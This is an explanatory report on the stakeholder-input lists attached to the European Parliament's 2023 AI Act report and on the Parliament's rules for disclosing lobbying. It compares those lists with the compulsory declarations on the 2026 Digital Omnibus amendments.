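# Lists of stakeholder input in the European Parliament's 2023 report on the AI Act

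## The 2023 report and the disclosure rules that applied to it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, attaches conditions to a longer list of uses that it classes as high-risk, and requires transparency about certain others, such as deepfakes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Such a proposal becomes law only once two other institutions agree on its wording: the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The Parliament set out its negotiating position in report A9-0188/2023, dated 22 May 2023. Two of the lawmakers who contributed to the report attached lists of those who had given them input, which makes it useful to people who study lobbying as well.

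The European Parliament's "report" on a bill is a set of amendments to the Commission's text, together with a draft resolution by which the whole chamber can adopt them. Committees prepare these reports, and one committee member, the rapporteur, drafts the text and leads the negotiation over it. Two committees were responsible for the AI Act, internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE), so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian Liberal. The Parliament reserves a joint procedure for important bills that fall to several committees and cannot be divided between them. Under this procedure, the two rapporteurs had to write a single draft, on which both committees voted together.

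In the procedure pages at the back of the report, the European Parliament (2023) dates the appointment of both men to 1 December 2021. Their draft, which the European Parliament (2022) published as a 161-page document, followed on 20 April 2022. The committees discussed the bill five times between January and October 2022 and adopted the report on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The plenary, meaning the full Parliament, voted on 14 June. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's official summary of that vote, lists 499 members in favour, 28 against and 93 abstaining. The plenary then sent the matter back to the committees so that they could open talks with the Council. The text was not yet law, and the amendments served as the Parliament's opening position in those talks.

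According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a summary of the report as the committees tabled it, members added bans on predictive policing, on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and on "real-time" biometric identification in public places. They also added the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list. Each of these changes affected businesses or people's rights, so those concerned had good reason to write to the drafters or ask to meet them.

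### How the 665 pages fit together

The report is 665 pages long, and its lists do not all have the same author. Pages 5 to 365 contain the draft resolution and 771 amendments, with the Commission's wording in the left column and the Parliament's in the right. The last amendment lists the information that makers of foundation models (large, general AI models that others build on) would have to enter in an EU database, including computing power and training time.

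A three-page explanatory statement comes next. The statement is the rapporteur's responsibility and nobody votes on it, though it must accord with the text that the committee adopted, under Rule 55 of the Rules of Procedure. This is the rule as it appears in the edition that the European Parliament (2023) issued on 8 May, three days before the committee vote. The co-rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, seem to have carried much of their statement over from the spring of 2022. They still refer to "the draft Report", and they describe a larger role for an AI Board, whereas the tabled amendments set up an AI Office. They write that most of their clarifications of how responsibilities are divided between the makers and users of AI systems "take into account concerns expressed by industry", but they don't name any company or association.

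Pages 369 to 662, nearly half the document, consist of opinions. An opinion is a set of amendments that another committee proposes to the committees responsible because the bill touches its own field. The committees responsible must vote on these amendments but can reject most of them, and Rule 56 requires them to annex every opinion to the report whether or not its amendments were adopted. These nearly 300 pages are therefore not, in themselves, the Parliament's position.

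Five committees delivered opinions, each with its own rapporteur. Eva Maydell drafted the opinion for industry, research and energy, Marcel Kolaja the one for culture and education, and Axel Voss the one for legal affairs. These three had the stronger status of "associated" committees, so the committees responsible had to accept without a vote any amendment that fell within the exclusive competence of one of the three. The committees for the environment and for transport gave ordinary opinions, and Josianne Cutajar was the rapporteur for transport.

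An annex at the end of an opinion is therefore the work of that opinion's rapporteur. The annex to the transport committee's opinion uses the clear term "rapporteur for the opinion", but the annex to the culture committee's opinion uses only "the rapporteur", which readers could mistake for Benifei and Tudorache, listed as "Rapporteur" on the report's title page. The tabled English text has two lists of input, one by Kolaja for the culture committee and one by Cutajar for the transport committee, and none by the co-rapporteurs. Kolaja's committee adopted its opinion on 15 June 2022 and Cutajar's on 12 July 2022, about ten months or more before the committees responsible voted, so neither list could include input from lobbying in the winter of 2022 and the spring of 2023.

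### The voluntary list

Kolaja and Cutajar used what is commonly called a legislative footprint, a public record of the outside interests that lawmakers heard while preparing a text. The instrument was then not quite six years old. Members had long been free to publish such a record on their own initiative, but there was no official structure for it, as the Green group noted in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament moves forward on transparency of decision-making and impact of lobbyists*. On 12 September 2016, the Bureau, which consists of the Parliament's President and fourteen vice-presidents, approved a standard form. According to the S&D Group's *S&Ds achieve step forward on transparency in European Parliament*, rapporteurs could choose to attach the form to draft reports and opinions, on both legislative and other files. Sylvie Guillaume, the Social Democrats' vice-president, who had led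 the discussions, added that among the member states only Latvia and Poland had anything similar.

By May 2023 the Rules of Procedure also contained the option, in the sixth paragraph of Article 4 of the code of conduct, an article otherwise about members' declarations of their own financial interests. Under this paragraph, rapporteurs "may voluntarily list" in the explanatory statement "outside interests who have been consulted on matters pertaining to the subject". A footnote refers to the Bureau's 2016 decision. The paragraph sets no threshold for which contacts to list, does not call for dates or topics, and assigns nobody to check the list.

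The meaning of a contact also varied. The Greens referred to organisations that members had "met with", the Social Democrats to those they had "been in contact with", and the code to those they had "consulted". The preamble to Kolaja's list uses a fourth wording, that the rapporteur "has received input" from the entities or persons named, in the preparation of the opinion and until the committee adopted it. This wording is the widest because it also covers input the rapporteur did not ask for. According to the preamble, the list was drawn up "on a purely voluntary basis" and under the rapporteur's exclusive responsibility. Cutajar's list has the heading about input but not the preamble.

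Read literally, the paragraph in the code covers only a rapporteur's own report, because it places the list in an explanatory statement, which opinions on bills do not have. The Bureau's form also covered opinions. All the rapporteurs who worked on the AI Act, including Benifei and Tudorache, could therefore choose whether to include a list, and did not have to give a reason for declining. The Parliament has since made such lists compulsory for rapporteurs, as it told the EU's auditors (European Parliament, 2024), but the change came too late for this report.

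### The duty to publish meetings

The second instrument was newer and stricter. The Parliament's constitutional affairs committee unanimously adopted a revision of the rules by the British Social Democrat Richard Corbett on 6 December 2018, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs will have to make their meetings with lobbyists known* (2018). The plenary approved the change on 31 January 2019, EU Reporter reported, so it was in force throughout the Parliament's work on the AI Act. Under Rule 11(3) in the May 2023 edition, rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs (members who follow a bill for other political groups) and committee chairs "shall" publish online, "for each report", every scheduled meeting with an interest representative. All other members "should" publish their meetings, which is a recommendation.

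For the AI Act, the duty applied to Benifei, Tudorache, their shadow rapporteurs and the chairs of the two committees responsible. It is less certain whether it also applied to Kolaja, Cutajar and the other rapporteurs for opinions. The rule refers to rapporteurs without qualification, which would include them, but it applies "for each report", and an opinion is not a report.

What counted as a meeting under Rule 11 depended on the word "scheduled" and on the status of the other party. The rule does not define "scheduled"; a video call entered in a diary would seem to qualify, and an exchange of emails would not. For the other party's status, the rule relies on the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission set the terms of their joint transparency register, a public database of organisations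 that lobby them. The rule does not mention meetings that a member's assistants held alone, and it sets no deadline for publication.

The agreement defines an interest representative, or lobbyist, as anyone who carries out an activity with the aim of influencing EU policy, legislation or decision-making. The many exceptions include spontaneous encounters, talks between a member and an individual citizen, and answers to a direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise (Secretariat of the Transparency Register, 2025). The agreement also exempts political parties, churches and the public authorities of the member states, so a rapporteur could hold a long, scheduled meeting with a national ministry about the AI Act without having to publish it.

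The voluntary list had no such limits. Kolaja's, for example, includes university researchers, and if they only answered his specific questions, the duty to publish meetings would not have covered them. On paper, the voluntary list was therefore broader in scope than the compulsory publication of meetings. Rule 11(3) imposes the duty "without prejudice to" the paragraph on voluntary lists, so rapporteurs could add a list but had to publish their meetings whether or not they did.

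Members seem to have known that rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and chairs would need help fulfilling their obligations. The decision approving the 2021 agreement, which passed by 645 votes to 5 with 49 abstentions, provided for guidelines to help them, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Interinstitutional agreement on mandatory transparency register* (2021).

### What happened to those who left something out

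A rapporteur who published no list of input, or an incomplete one, broke no rule, because the provision said that rapporteurs "may voluntarily" publish one. The code of conduct carried penalties for breaches. After an advisory committee of five members had examined a suspected breach, the President could issue a reprimand, withhold the member's daily allowance for two to thirty days, or suspend the member from parliamentary activities, also for two to thirty days. Rule 21 allowed a committee to dismiss a rapporteur who had breached the code, if the leaders of the political groups proposed it.

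The duty to publish meetings was binding but had no penalty of its own, so on the text of the rules alone, a rapporteur who published nothing risked criticism in the press more than punishment by the Parliament. The duty was in Rule 11, outside the code of conduct. The Parliament's general list of penalties, in Rule 176, applied to serious breaches of Rule 10, which deals with matters such as disruption, offensive language and harassment, and to any other cases that another rule or a Bureau decision provided for. Rule 11(3) made no such provision. A President might perhaps have argued that a rapporteur who concealed meetings had breached "openness", one of the general principles in the code's first article, but this would have been an indirect basis for a reprimand.

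### An amendment by email

An invented case shows how the two instruments differ. A company called Larkfield sells software for ranking job applicants, a use that the Commission had placed on the high-risk list. In March 2022 Larkfield emails a rapporteur three amendments that would narrow the entry on employment. An assistant finds one of them sensible and copies it into the draft. Nobody from Larkfield meets the rapporteur or asks for a meeting.

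Larkfield was lobbying. The negotiators of the 2021 agreement expressly covered preparing amendments as well as organising meetings, as WiredGov's *Agreement on a Mandatory Transparency Register* reported. But the duty in Rule 11(3) arises from a scheduled meeting, and there was none, so the rapporteur's meeting record is complete without an entry for Larkfield. If the company had signed up to the transparency register, a searcher could find its interests and lobbying resources there, but nothing connecting it to the email or the amendment.

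A list of input could name Larkfield. The code uses the word "consulted", so a rapporteur might in good conscience leave the company out because nobody had asked for its views. The form, however, refers to input received, which plainly includes Larkfield's amendments. Even then, the entry would give only the company's name, not that it had supplied wording or which words survived. If a competitor instead met the same rapporteur for half an hour and left no documents, the meeting record would have to show the visit, but the list of input may or may not.

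Whether the email should appear in the public record therefore depends on who received it. If Larkfield had written to Kolaja, the terms at the head of his list would have covered the email, and its absence from the list would have been an omission, at least by his own standard. If Larkfield had written to Benifei or Tudorache, neither instrument would have produced a public record of it.

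## Which organisations the report names

Benifei and Tudorache published no list of the people and organisations that gave them input. In the English text that the European Parliament tabled, their explanatory statement runs from page 366 to page 368. It ends with a paragraph on the aims of the AI Act, and the industry committee's opinion begins on the next page. The table of contents shows no list either, but this proves little, because it also omits the lists at the end of Kolaja's and Cutajar's opinions.

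The French version has no list of stakeholder input either. In the European Parliament's 722-page *Rapport sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2023), the co-rapporteurs' statement takes up pages 396 to 398, and no list follows it. The draft of April 2022 had no list either. The table of contents in its French edition, the European Parliament's *Projet de résolution législative du Parlement européen*, has entries only for the resolution and the explanatory statement. The statement starts on page 169 of 171, so it is three pages long, as in the tabled French version, and a list of any length would have needed more space. The minutes of 14 June 2023, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), give A9-0188/2023 as the only text tabled, and so record no correction or separate annex that could have added a list before the plenary vote.

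The gap matters because the co-rapporteurs wrote the draft that everyone else amended, and they worked on it for longer than any of the advisory rapporteurs. More than seventeen months passed between their appointment and the committee vote, compared with eleven months for Kolaja and eight for Cutajar.

Three of the five opinions have no list either. Eva Maydell's, for the industry committee, ends on page 413 with rules for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new products. Her justification is largely about the needs of companies, for which she wants "clearer guidelines, simpler tools and more efficient resources", so it would be useful to know which companies she heard from. Her draft, the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), is dated 3 March, only seven weeks after her appointment. Axel Voss's opinion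 for legal affairs ends on page 527 with an amendment to an annex. It has no introductory justification, and the separate edition, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), also goes straight from the cover to the amendments. Susana Solís Pérez's opinion for the environment committee ends on page 591, also without a list. So only two of the seven rapporteurs who worked on the bill named anyone.

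### Kolaja's list for culture and education

Kolaja, a member of the Czech Pirate Party, put his list on page 454, directly after his committee's last amendment. He alone took responsibility for it. Its fifteen entries are in alphabetical order, with individuals sorted by first name.

| Name on the list | Who they are | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Access Now | International digital rights group | Civil society |
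| Baptiste Caramiaux | Researcher at the CNRS, the French national research centre, and Sorbonne Université | Academic |
| BEUC | European umbrella group of national consumer organisations | Civil society |
| Defenddigitalme | British group that campaigns for children's privacy in education | Civil society |
| EDRi | European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups | Civil society |
| European Disability Forum | Umbrella group of disabled people's organisations | Civil society |
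| Huawei | Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones | Company |
| International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions | Worldwide library body | Library association |
| Joanna Bryson | Professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin | Academic |
| Liber Europe | Association of European research libraries | Library association |
| Maldita.es | Spanish fact-checking foundation | Civil society |
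| Martin Senftleben (printed as "Senftlebe") | Professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam | Academic |
| Meaning Processing Ltd. | A company, to judge by its name; Kolaja adds no description | Company |
| Saidot Ltd. | Finnish company that sells software for managing AI risks | Company |
| Scio.cz | Czech company that produces school tests and entrance exams | Company |

Many of those named work on subjects where Kolaja wanted changes. In his justification, he proposed expanding the high-risk list to include software that monitors students during tests or decides what they should study. Defenddigitalme campaigns on how schools use children's data, and Scio sells tests. Kolaja also proposed banning remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places. Access Now and EDRi had both campaigned for such a ban. The library associations and Senftleben,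 who works on copyright, are relevant to the committee's work on culture.

Huawei's presence on a list about culture and education is harder to explain, though one amendment does concern its industry. The Commission had classed AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, and Kolaja's committee added telecommunications.

### Cutajar's list for transport and tourism

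In the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), Cutajar, a Maltese Social Democrat, describes her general approach as being "to give a voice to the transport sector". She writes that three points emerged from a "consultation and research phase": existing safety rules for each branch of transport should take precedence in some cases, EU standards should respect international ones, and the act should not impede research in controlled settings. Her list is on page 660 of the report and has thirteen entries in no obvious order, most of them abbreviations.

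| Name on the list | Who they are | Type |
|---|---|---|
| BEUC | European umbrella group of national consumer organisations | Civil society |
| ETF | European Transport Workers' Federation | Trade union |
| Google | American technology company | Company |
| Amazon | American retail and cloud computing company | Company |
| Airbus | European aircraft maker | Company |
| Hitachi | Japanese industrial group whose products include trains | Company |
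| DG MOVE | The Commission's transport department | Public body |
| DG Connect | The Commission's digital policy department | Public body |
| EASA | European Union Aviation Safety Agency | Public body |
| AMCHAM | American Chamber of Commerce | Business association |
| ACEA | European Automobile Manufacturers' Association | Business association |
| CLEPA | European Association of Automotive Suppliers | Business association |
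| Ericsson | Swedish maker of telecommunications equipment | Company |

Cutajar does not spell out the abbreviations, and two of them are ambiguous. ETF could be the European Transport Workers' Federation or the European Training Foundation, an EU agency. The federation is much more likely, because the opinion includes an amendment on the rights of transport workers whose employers manage them with AI. AMCHAM could be the American chamber of commerce that represents companies to the EU in Brussels, or one of the national chambers with the same short name. The French version, which has the same thirteen entries on page 717, changes EASA to AESA and AMCHAM to CCAF. CCAF looks like an abbreviation for the American chamber in France, but the translator may have been guessing. All of these chambers are business associations, so the ambiguity does not affect the counts below.

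### The balance between business and other interests

BEUC is the only name on both lists. Together they therefore contain 27 different names, not 28.

| Type | Kolaja | Cutajar | Both lists, BEUC counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Business associations | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Civil society organisations | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Library associations | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
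| Academics | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Public bodies | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **13** | **27** |
| Business interests (companies and business associations) | 4 (27%) | 8 (62%) | 12 (44%) |
| Business interests, leaving out public bodies | 4 of 15 (27%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |

Cutajar's percentage depends heavily on whether the three public bodies are counted. DG MOVE and DG Connect belong to the Commission, which proposed the law, and EASA is the EU agency that oversees aviation safety. A rapporteur would be expected to talk to all three, and they are not the kind of outside interests people usually worry about when they worry about lobbying. Without them, the total falls from thirteen to ten while the number of business interests stays at eight, so the business share rises from 62% to 80%. The other two organisations are BEUC and the transport workers' federation.

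Kolaja named no public bodies, so excluding them leaves his business share at 27%. One could arguably exclude his three academics too, because they probably spoke for themselves and not for an organised interest. That would leave four business interests among twelve names, or 33%. The difference between the two lists is large by any of these methods, and it is the most solid result of the counts.

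The combined figure of 44% is much less useful. It is roughly an average of two lists, one about schools, media and culture and the other about cars, aircraft and trains, and it would change if either rapporteur had been a little more thorough. One more company would raise Kolaja's share from 27% to 31%. The count also gives every name the same weight. Saidot, a small firm, counts as much as Google, and ACEA counts once although it represents most of the large car makers in Europe. On the other side, EDRi and BEUC also count once each, although each represents dozens of member groups.

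### What an entry leaves out

Neither list gives dates or shows how often each contact took place, what it was about or what the organisation wanted. Cutajar's list would therefore be the same whether business accounted for most of her contacts or a minority of them. If each of the eight business interests on it had contacted her three times and each of the other five names once, business would account for 24 of 29 contacts, or 83%. If the business interests had contacted her once each and the others three times each, the share would be 8 of 23, or 35%.

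Huawei's entry consists of one word, so it doesn't show what position the company took. Huawei might have opposed the amendment that added telecommunications to the high-risk list, since it would have brought new obligations for AI in networks. It might have supported the amendment, for example in the hope that clear rules would help a supplier that several governments distrusted. Or it might have written to Kolaja about something else.

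Connecting a name to an amendment is even harder. In his justification for a proposed ban on biometric identification, Kolaja attributes the idea to a resolution that the Parliament passed on 6 October 2021 about the use of AI by the police and the courts. The ban is also close to what Access Now and EDRi were asking for. The two groups may have influenced the earlier resolution, made him more determined, or told him what he already believed.

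Cutajar's opinion raises the same difficulty. One of its amendments describes EASA's roadmap for AI, with its three levels from assistance for humans to full automation, and calls for oversight specific to aviation. EASA is on her list, so the agency may well have supplied the material. But Airbus is also on the list and had an obvious interest in the subject. Her office could also have read the roadmap itself, since it was public.

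Two committees made nearly the same change to the article on codes of conduct. The Commission wanted companies to be able to draw up these codes with the involvement of stakeholders and the organisations representing them. Kolaja's committee added a reference to trade unions and consumer organisations in particular, and Voss's committee adopted nearly the same addition almost three months later. BEUC, a consumer organisation on Kolaja's list, is a plausible source, but that list includes no trade union. Voss published no list, and his committee may have taken the wording from Kolaja's.

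### Organisations missing from the lists

An organisation that is not on a list may still have been in touch with the rapporteur. Kolaja or Cutajar could have forgotten an email or decided that a brief conversation did not count. An assistant may have dealt with a lobbyist without the rapporteur thinking of the contact as input.

Kolaja wanted to classify AI that recommends or ranks audiovisual content as high-risk, which would have affected Google, the owner of YouTube, and Amazon, which runs a video service. Cutajar's list shows that both companies were in contact with a rapporteur on the same bill. Kolaja's list includes neither of them, nor any broadcaster, film company or news publisher, although he also wanted the high-risk category to cover machine-written news articles. Perhaps none of them approached him, or some did and he left them out.

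Kolaja's committee finally adopted amendments that add several uses of AI in education to the high-risk list but nothing on news or audiovisual content. Instead, one amendment would require those who provide or use systems that recommend news and cultural works to disclose the main parameters behind the recommendations, which is a lighter obligation. Political bargaining or lobbying could explain why the proposal changed. Any lobbying may not have involved Kolaja, because other committee members can also table amendments and negotiate over the text. His list covers only the input he received himself.

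Cutajar's list has similar gaps. She discusses aviation, road, rail and maritime transport in her justification, but names no shipping company, port or shipowners' association. She also names no tourism organisation, although tourism is in her committee's title and one of the amendments is about biometrics in transport and tourism. She may have heard about shipping from the transport workers' federation, which has members at sea, or from DG MOVE, which is responsible for maritime policy. The gap in the list does not mean that the shipping industry took no interest in the AI Act.

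The early cut-off date matters more for Kolaja than his role as an advisory rapporteur would suggest. He also sat on one of the two committees responsible and voted for the full report eleven months after his list closed. Anyone who lobbied him in between is missing from the list, even if they lobbied him on the same amendments.

The lists are a poor basis for estimating how much of the lobbying on the AI Act came from business. They cover only two of the seven rapporteurs. Those two chose to publish, so they may have differed from the other five in whom they met or in how they felt about disclosing it. Both also worked on narrow subjects. A rapporteur who wants to give the transport sector a voice will hear from car makers, and one who works on schools and libraries will hear from librarians. Businesses are a minority on Kolaja's list and a majority on Cutajar's, so each list alone would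 lead to the opposite conclusion about who sought to influence the Parliament.

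## Declarations of input under the later rules

Three months after its vote on the AI Act, the Parliament made lists of input compulsory. The Qatargate scandal prompted the change. It broke in December 2022, when Belgian authorities opened criminal proceedings against current and former members whom they suspected of taking money from foreign states. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's President, responded with a 14-point plan, and Gabriele Bischoff, a German Social Democrat, turned part of it into amendments to the Rules of Procedure. The plenary adopted them on 13 September 2023 by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* (2023). They took effect on 1 November, more than five months after Benifei and Tudorache tabled their report.

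The 93 votes against are a poor measure of opposition to the lists because the package also covered gifts, second jobs and conflicts of interest. The centre-right EPP group had opposed the package in committee. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green, attributed the group's opposition to a new duty for members to declare their assets, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs toughen up draft ‘Bischoff’ report reforming transparency and ethics rules*.

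### What rapporteurs must declare

The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure with a view to strengthening integrity* (2023) shows the old and new rules side by side. A new article on the "declaration of input" replaces the old paragraph on voluntary lists. It requires rapporteurs to list "the entities or persons from whom they received input" on the subject of the file, in an annex to their report or opinion. The article therefore expressly covers rapporteurs for opinions but not shadow rapporteurs, even though shadow rapporteurs negotiate the compromises on which a committee finally votes.

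The new code also protects confidential sources. A rapporteur must leave out a name if publishing it would endanger someone's life, physical integrity or liberty, and may leave one out for "other compelling reasons". In both cases the rapporteur declares the contact to the President, who either keeps it confidential or decides to publish it anonymously or after a delay.

Leaving out a name without such a reason is now a breach of the code of conduct. An advisory committee of eight sitting members monitors compliance, accepts tips directly and recommends penalties, but the President decides. The maximum loss of daily allowance and the maximum suspension both rose from 30 to 60 days. The Parliament must also publish any penalty on the member's web page, normally for at least two years. The duty to publish meetings moved into the code too, so breaches of it can now be penalised. It applies to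 all members and covers meetings that their assistants attend on their behalf.

Under the code, the President can order a member to correct an entry about a meeting within 15 days. Oddly, the article on input does not refer to this procedure, so a faulty list can seemingly be dealt with only through the general procedure involving the advisory committee.

The 2023 wording lasted less than two years. Its phrase "entities or persons", read literally, covered constituents, fellow members and the Commission's own staff. According to the European Parliament, the plenary adopted a narrower text on 17 June 2025 by 653 votes to 0, with 15 abstentions, after Sven Simon, a German Christian Democrat, had steered it through the constitutional affairs committee. The decision, *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure concerning the declaration of input* (2025), refers to an April 2024 letter from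 the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs but gives no reasons.

Rapporteurs now have to list only interest representatives, as the 2021 agreement on the transparency register defines them, and public authorities of countries outside the EU, and only those whose input they included in the report or opinion. The invented company Larkfield would have to be listed for its email, because one of its three amendments went into the draft. If the assistant had rejected all three, the company would not have to appear. An organisation that asked a rapporteur to keep the Commission's text unchanged would not have to appear either, unless the rapporteur could be said to have "included" a request for no change.

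On the same day, the Parliament exempted reports on whether to lift or defend a member's legal immunity (European Parliament, *Interpretations of Article 3(5), first subparagraph, and Article 8 of Annex I*, 2025).

### The declarations on the 2026 changes to the AI Act

The Parliament soon applied the narrower rule to a bill amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed this bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 to simplify the act and postpone parts of it. The Parliament's report on the bill, A10-0073/2026 (document number PE782.530v02-00), is dated 19 March 2026. The same two committees were responsible, and their co-rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. They proposed fixed dates for the delayed high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.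 The committees adopted the report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

The co-rapporteurs' declaration, on page 69, has 27 lines but only 25 different names, because two associations, Orgalim (technology industries) and Applia (home appliances), appear twice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who drafted the legal affairs opinion, listed 15 names, with Volkswagen appearing twice. Vivien Costanzo, a German Social Democrat, named six for the transport committee. Emma Rafowicz, a French Socialist, declared that she had included no stakeholder input in the culture committee's opinion.

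| Type | Kokalari and McNamara | Lagodinsky | Costanzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6: Black Forest Labs, Google Ireland, "Hetch", IBM, Microsoft, Mistral | 9: Adobe, DKB, E.ON, Indeed, Logitech, Milestone Systems, OpenAI, Philips, Volkswagen | 3: Bosch, Einride, TUI |
| Business associations | 10: Allied for Startups, Applia, Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, DOT Europe, European Banking Federation, Mouvement des Entreprises de France, Orgalim, TAM Ireland, TIC Council | 4: Bitkom, COCIR, German Association of Local Public Utilities, German Chamber of Commerce | 1: Bitkom |
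| Civil society | 6: Access Now, Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Countering Digital Hate, EDRi, The Future Society, Save the Children Europe | 2: Mozilla Foundation, vzbv | 2: BEUC, European Transport Safety Council |
| Public bodies | 2: Coimisiún na Meán, Norwegian digitalisation minister | 0 | 0 |
| Public-private body | 1: AI Sweden | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **15** | **6** |
| Business interests | 16 (64%) | 13 (87%) | 4 (67%) |
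| Business interests, leaving out public bodies | 16 of 23 (70%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The three lists together have 45 different names, of which 32 (71%) are business interests. Only Bitkom, the German digital industry association, is on more than one list. Most of the names are easy to classify. "Hetch" may be a misprint for Heetch, a French ride-hailing company, and TAM Ireland is an industry body that measures television audiences. AI Sweden, a national centre that the state and its partners fund jointly, fits none of the types used for 2023. None of the lists includes a trade union, a library association or an individual academic, all of which appeared in 2023. Access Now, EDRi, BEUC and Google were also on the earlier lists, where Google appeared under its plain company name.

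The lists also reflect where the rapporteurs come from. Kokalari and McNamara named two Swedish organisations and three with an Irish name or address. Seven of Lagodinsky's fifteen names are German. This is probably partly because companies and associations can more easily approach a member from their own country.

The co-rapporteurs' declaration has errors that a simple check would have caught. The Norwegian minister is listed under interest representatives, while the heading for non-EU authorities is empty. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, is a public authority of a member state, so the narrower rule did not require its inclusion. The duplicates suggest that the two offices each supplied names and that somebody combined them.

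### The two forms compared

| | 2023 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Optional | Compulsory |
| Rapporteurs who made a declaration | 2 of 7 | 5 of 5, including one who declared no input |
| Lead rapporteurs | No list | Joint list of 25 names |
| Author | The rapporteur for the opinion | The rapporteur or co-rapporteurs concerned |
| Whose input | Any entity or person | Interest representatives and non-EU authorities |
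| Which input | Input received | Input received and included in the text |
| Period covered | Kolaja: until his committee adopted the opinion; Cutajar: not stated | Opinions: until adoption in committee; co-rapporteurs: preparation of the draft report |
| Detail | Names only | Names only |

The rule change probably explains the wider coverage. Kokalari and McNamara might have published a list anyway, as Kolaja and Cutajar did, but Rafowicz seems very unlikely to have included an annex voluntarily, since she had nothing to list. The co-rapporteurs' list is the largest gain for readers interested in the main negotiators.

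The period covered makes the gain smaller than it looks. Kokalari and McNamara declared input that they received "in the preparation of the draft report". Unlike the wording used for opinions, theirs does not extend to the committee's adoption of the text. They had eight weeks between their appointment and the vote, and their declaration does not cover an organisation that approached them only after the draft was out, while they were negotiating amendments. They may have listed such organisations anyway.

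An entry now means that the rapporteur declares the input went into the text, but it does not show which passage. For example, the committees added a ban on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, with an exception for providers that have effective safety measures. The co-rapporteurs' list includes the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators. The campaigners may have asked for the ban and the company for the exception, or the idea may have come from the legal affairs committee, which had adopted a similar ban three weeks earlier.

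The business share is much harder to interpret. Excluding public bodies, it was 50% on the 2023 lists and 74% on the 2026 lists, but the earlier figure comes only from the culture and transport committees and the later one mostly from the co-rapporteurs and the legal affairs committee. In transport, the only committee with names in both years, the share fell from 80% to 67%. The transport committee had only six names in 2026, so replacing one company with a consumer group would have lowered its share to 50%.

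The bill and the political climate also differed. In 2022 the committees were deciding what obligations to create, while in 2026 they were working on a proposal to simplify and delay them, which gave companies more to agree with. Because the rule now covers only input that rapporteurs used, a business-friendly bill could produce a list made up mostly of businesses even if just as many NGOs had sent input. The narrower definition also excludes some names from the earlier lists, so Cutajar would no longer need to list the two Commission departments or the aviation safety agency.

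The sharpest contrast between the two reports is that Kolaja listed fifteen names and Rafowicz listed none. Rafowicz had only about six weeks to prepare her opinion, whereas Kolaja had eleven months. Rafowicz could also have met many interest representatives and still correctly listed none, provided that nothing they told her went into her text.

### The arguments over compulsory lists

The case for making declarations compulsory rests partly on the weakness of voluntary disclosure. Transparency International EU's background paper *EU legislative footprint* (2015) argued that existing initiatives did not give citizens comprehensive data on who had tried to influence which law, how and with what resources. The 2023 report supports this argument, because five of seven rapporteurs published nothing. The Greens/EFA group wanted lists so that voters could see whether members had heard a fair range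 of interests. That balance is harder to judge from a list of names, and harder still since 2025, when the rule stopped covering those whom a rapporteur had heard and turned down.

Members debated the reform as a whole on 11 September 2023, though not the lists in particular. The verbatim record is the European Parliament's *Spremembe Poslovnika Evropskega parlamenta za krepitev integritete, neodvisnosti in odgovornosti* (2023). Bischoff conceded that no rules could prevent corruption completely, but argued that transparency makes it harder. Benifei, who had published no list on the AI Act, spoke in favour. Damian Boeselager, a German Green, asked him whether the reform infringed members' freedom to exercise their mandate. Benifei replied that any limit on a parliamentarian was delicate, but that these rules simply increased transparency and were "a form of collective scrutiny".

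Dorien Rookmaker, a Dutch Conservative, objected that the Parliament lacked enforcement, not rules, and called the reform "panic football". She wanted a proper risk analysis first, and integrity training for members. László Trócsányi, a Hungarian member outside the political groups, dismissed the package as bureaucracy presented as ethics. The suspects in Qatargate, he wrote, had not got into trouble by failing to fill in tables on the Parliament's website. He was right that a member who takes bribes is unlikely to declare them. That is an objection to the lists as a remedy for corruption, but they are also useful for showing the ordinary, legal lobbying that shapes a bill.

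Nobody in the debate objected that the lists would be too long. The closest anyone came was the 2025 decision, which removed whole classes of names without a single vote against. A list that included every constituent's email would be tedious to compile and read. The narrower rule avoids this, but it leaves the rapporteur to decide whose input counts as "included", and outsiders have no practical way to check that choice.

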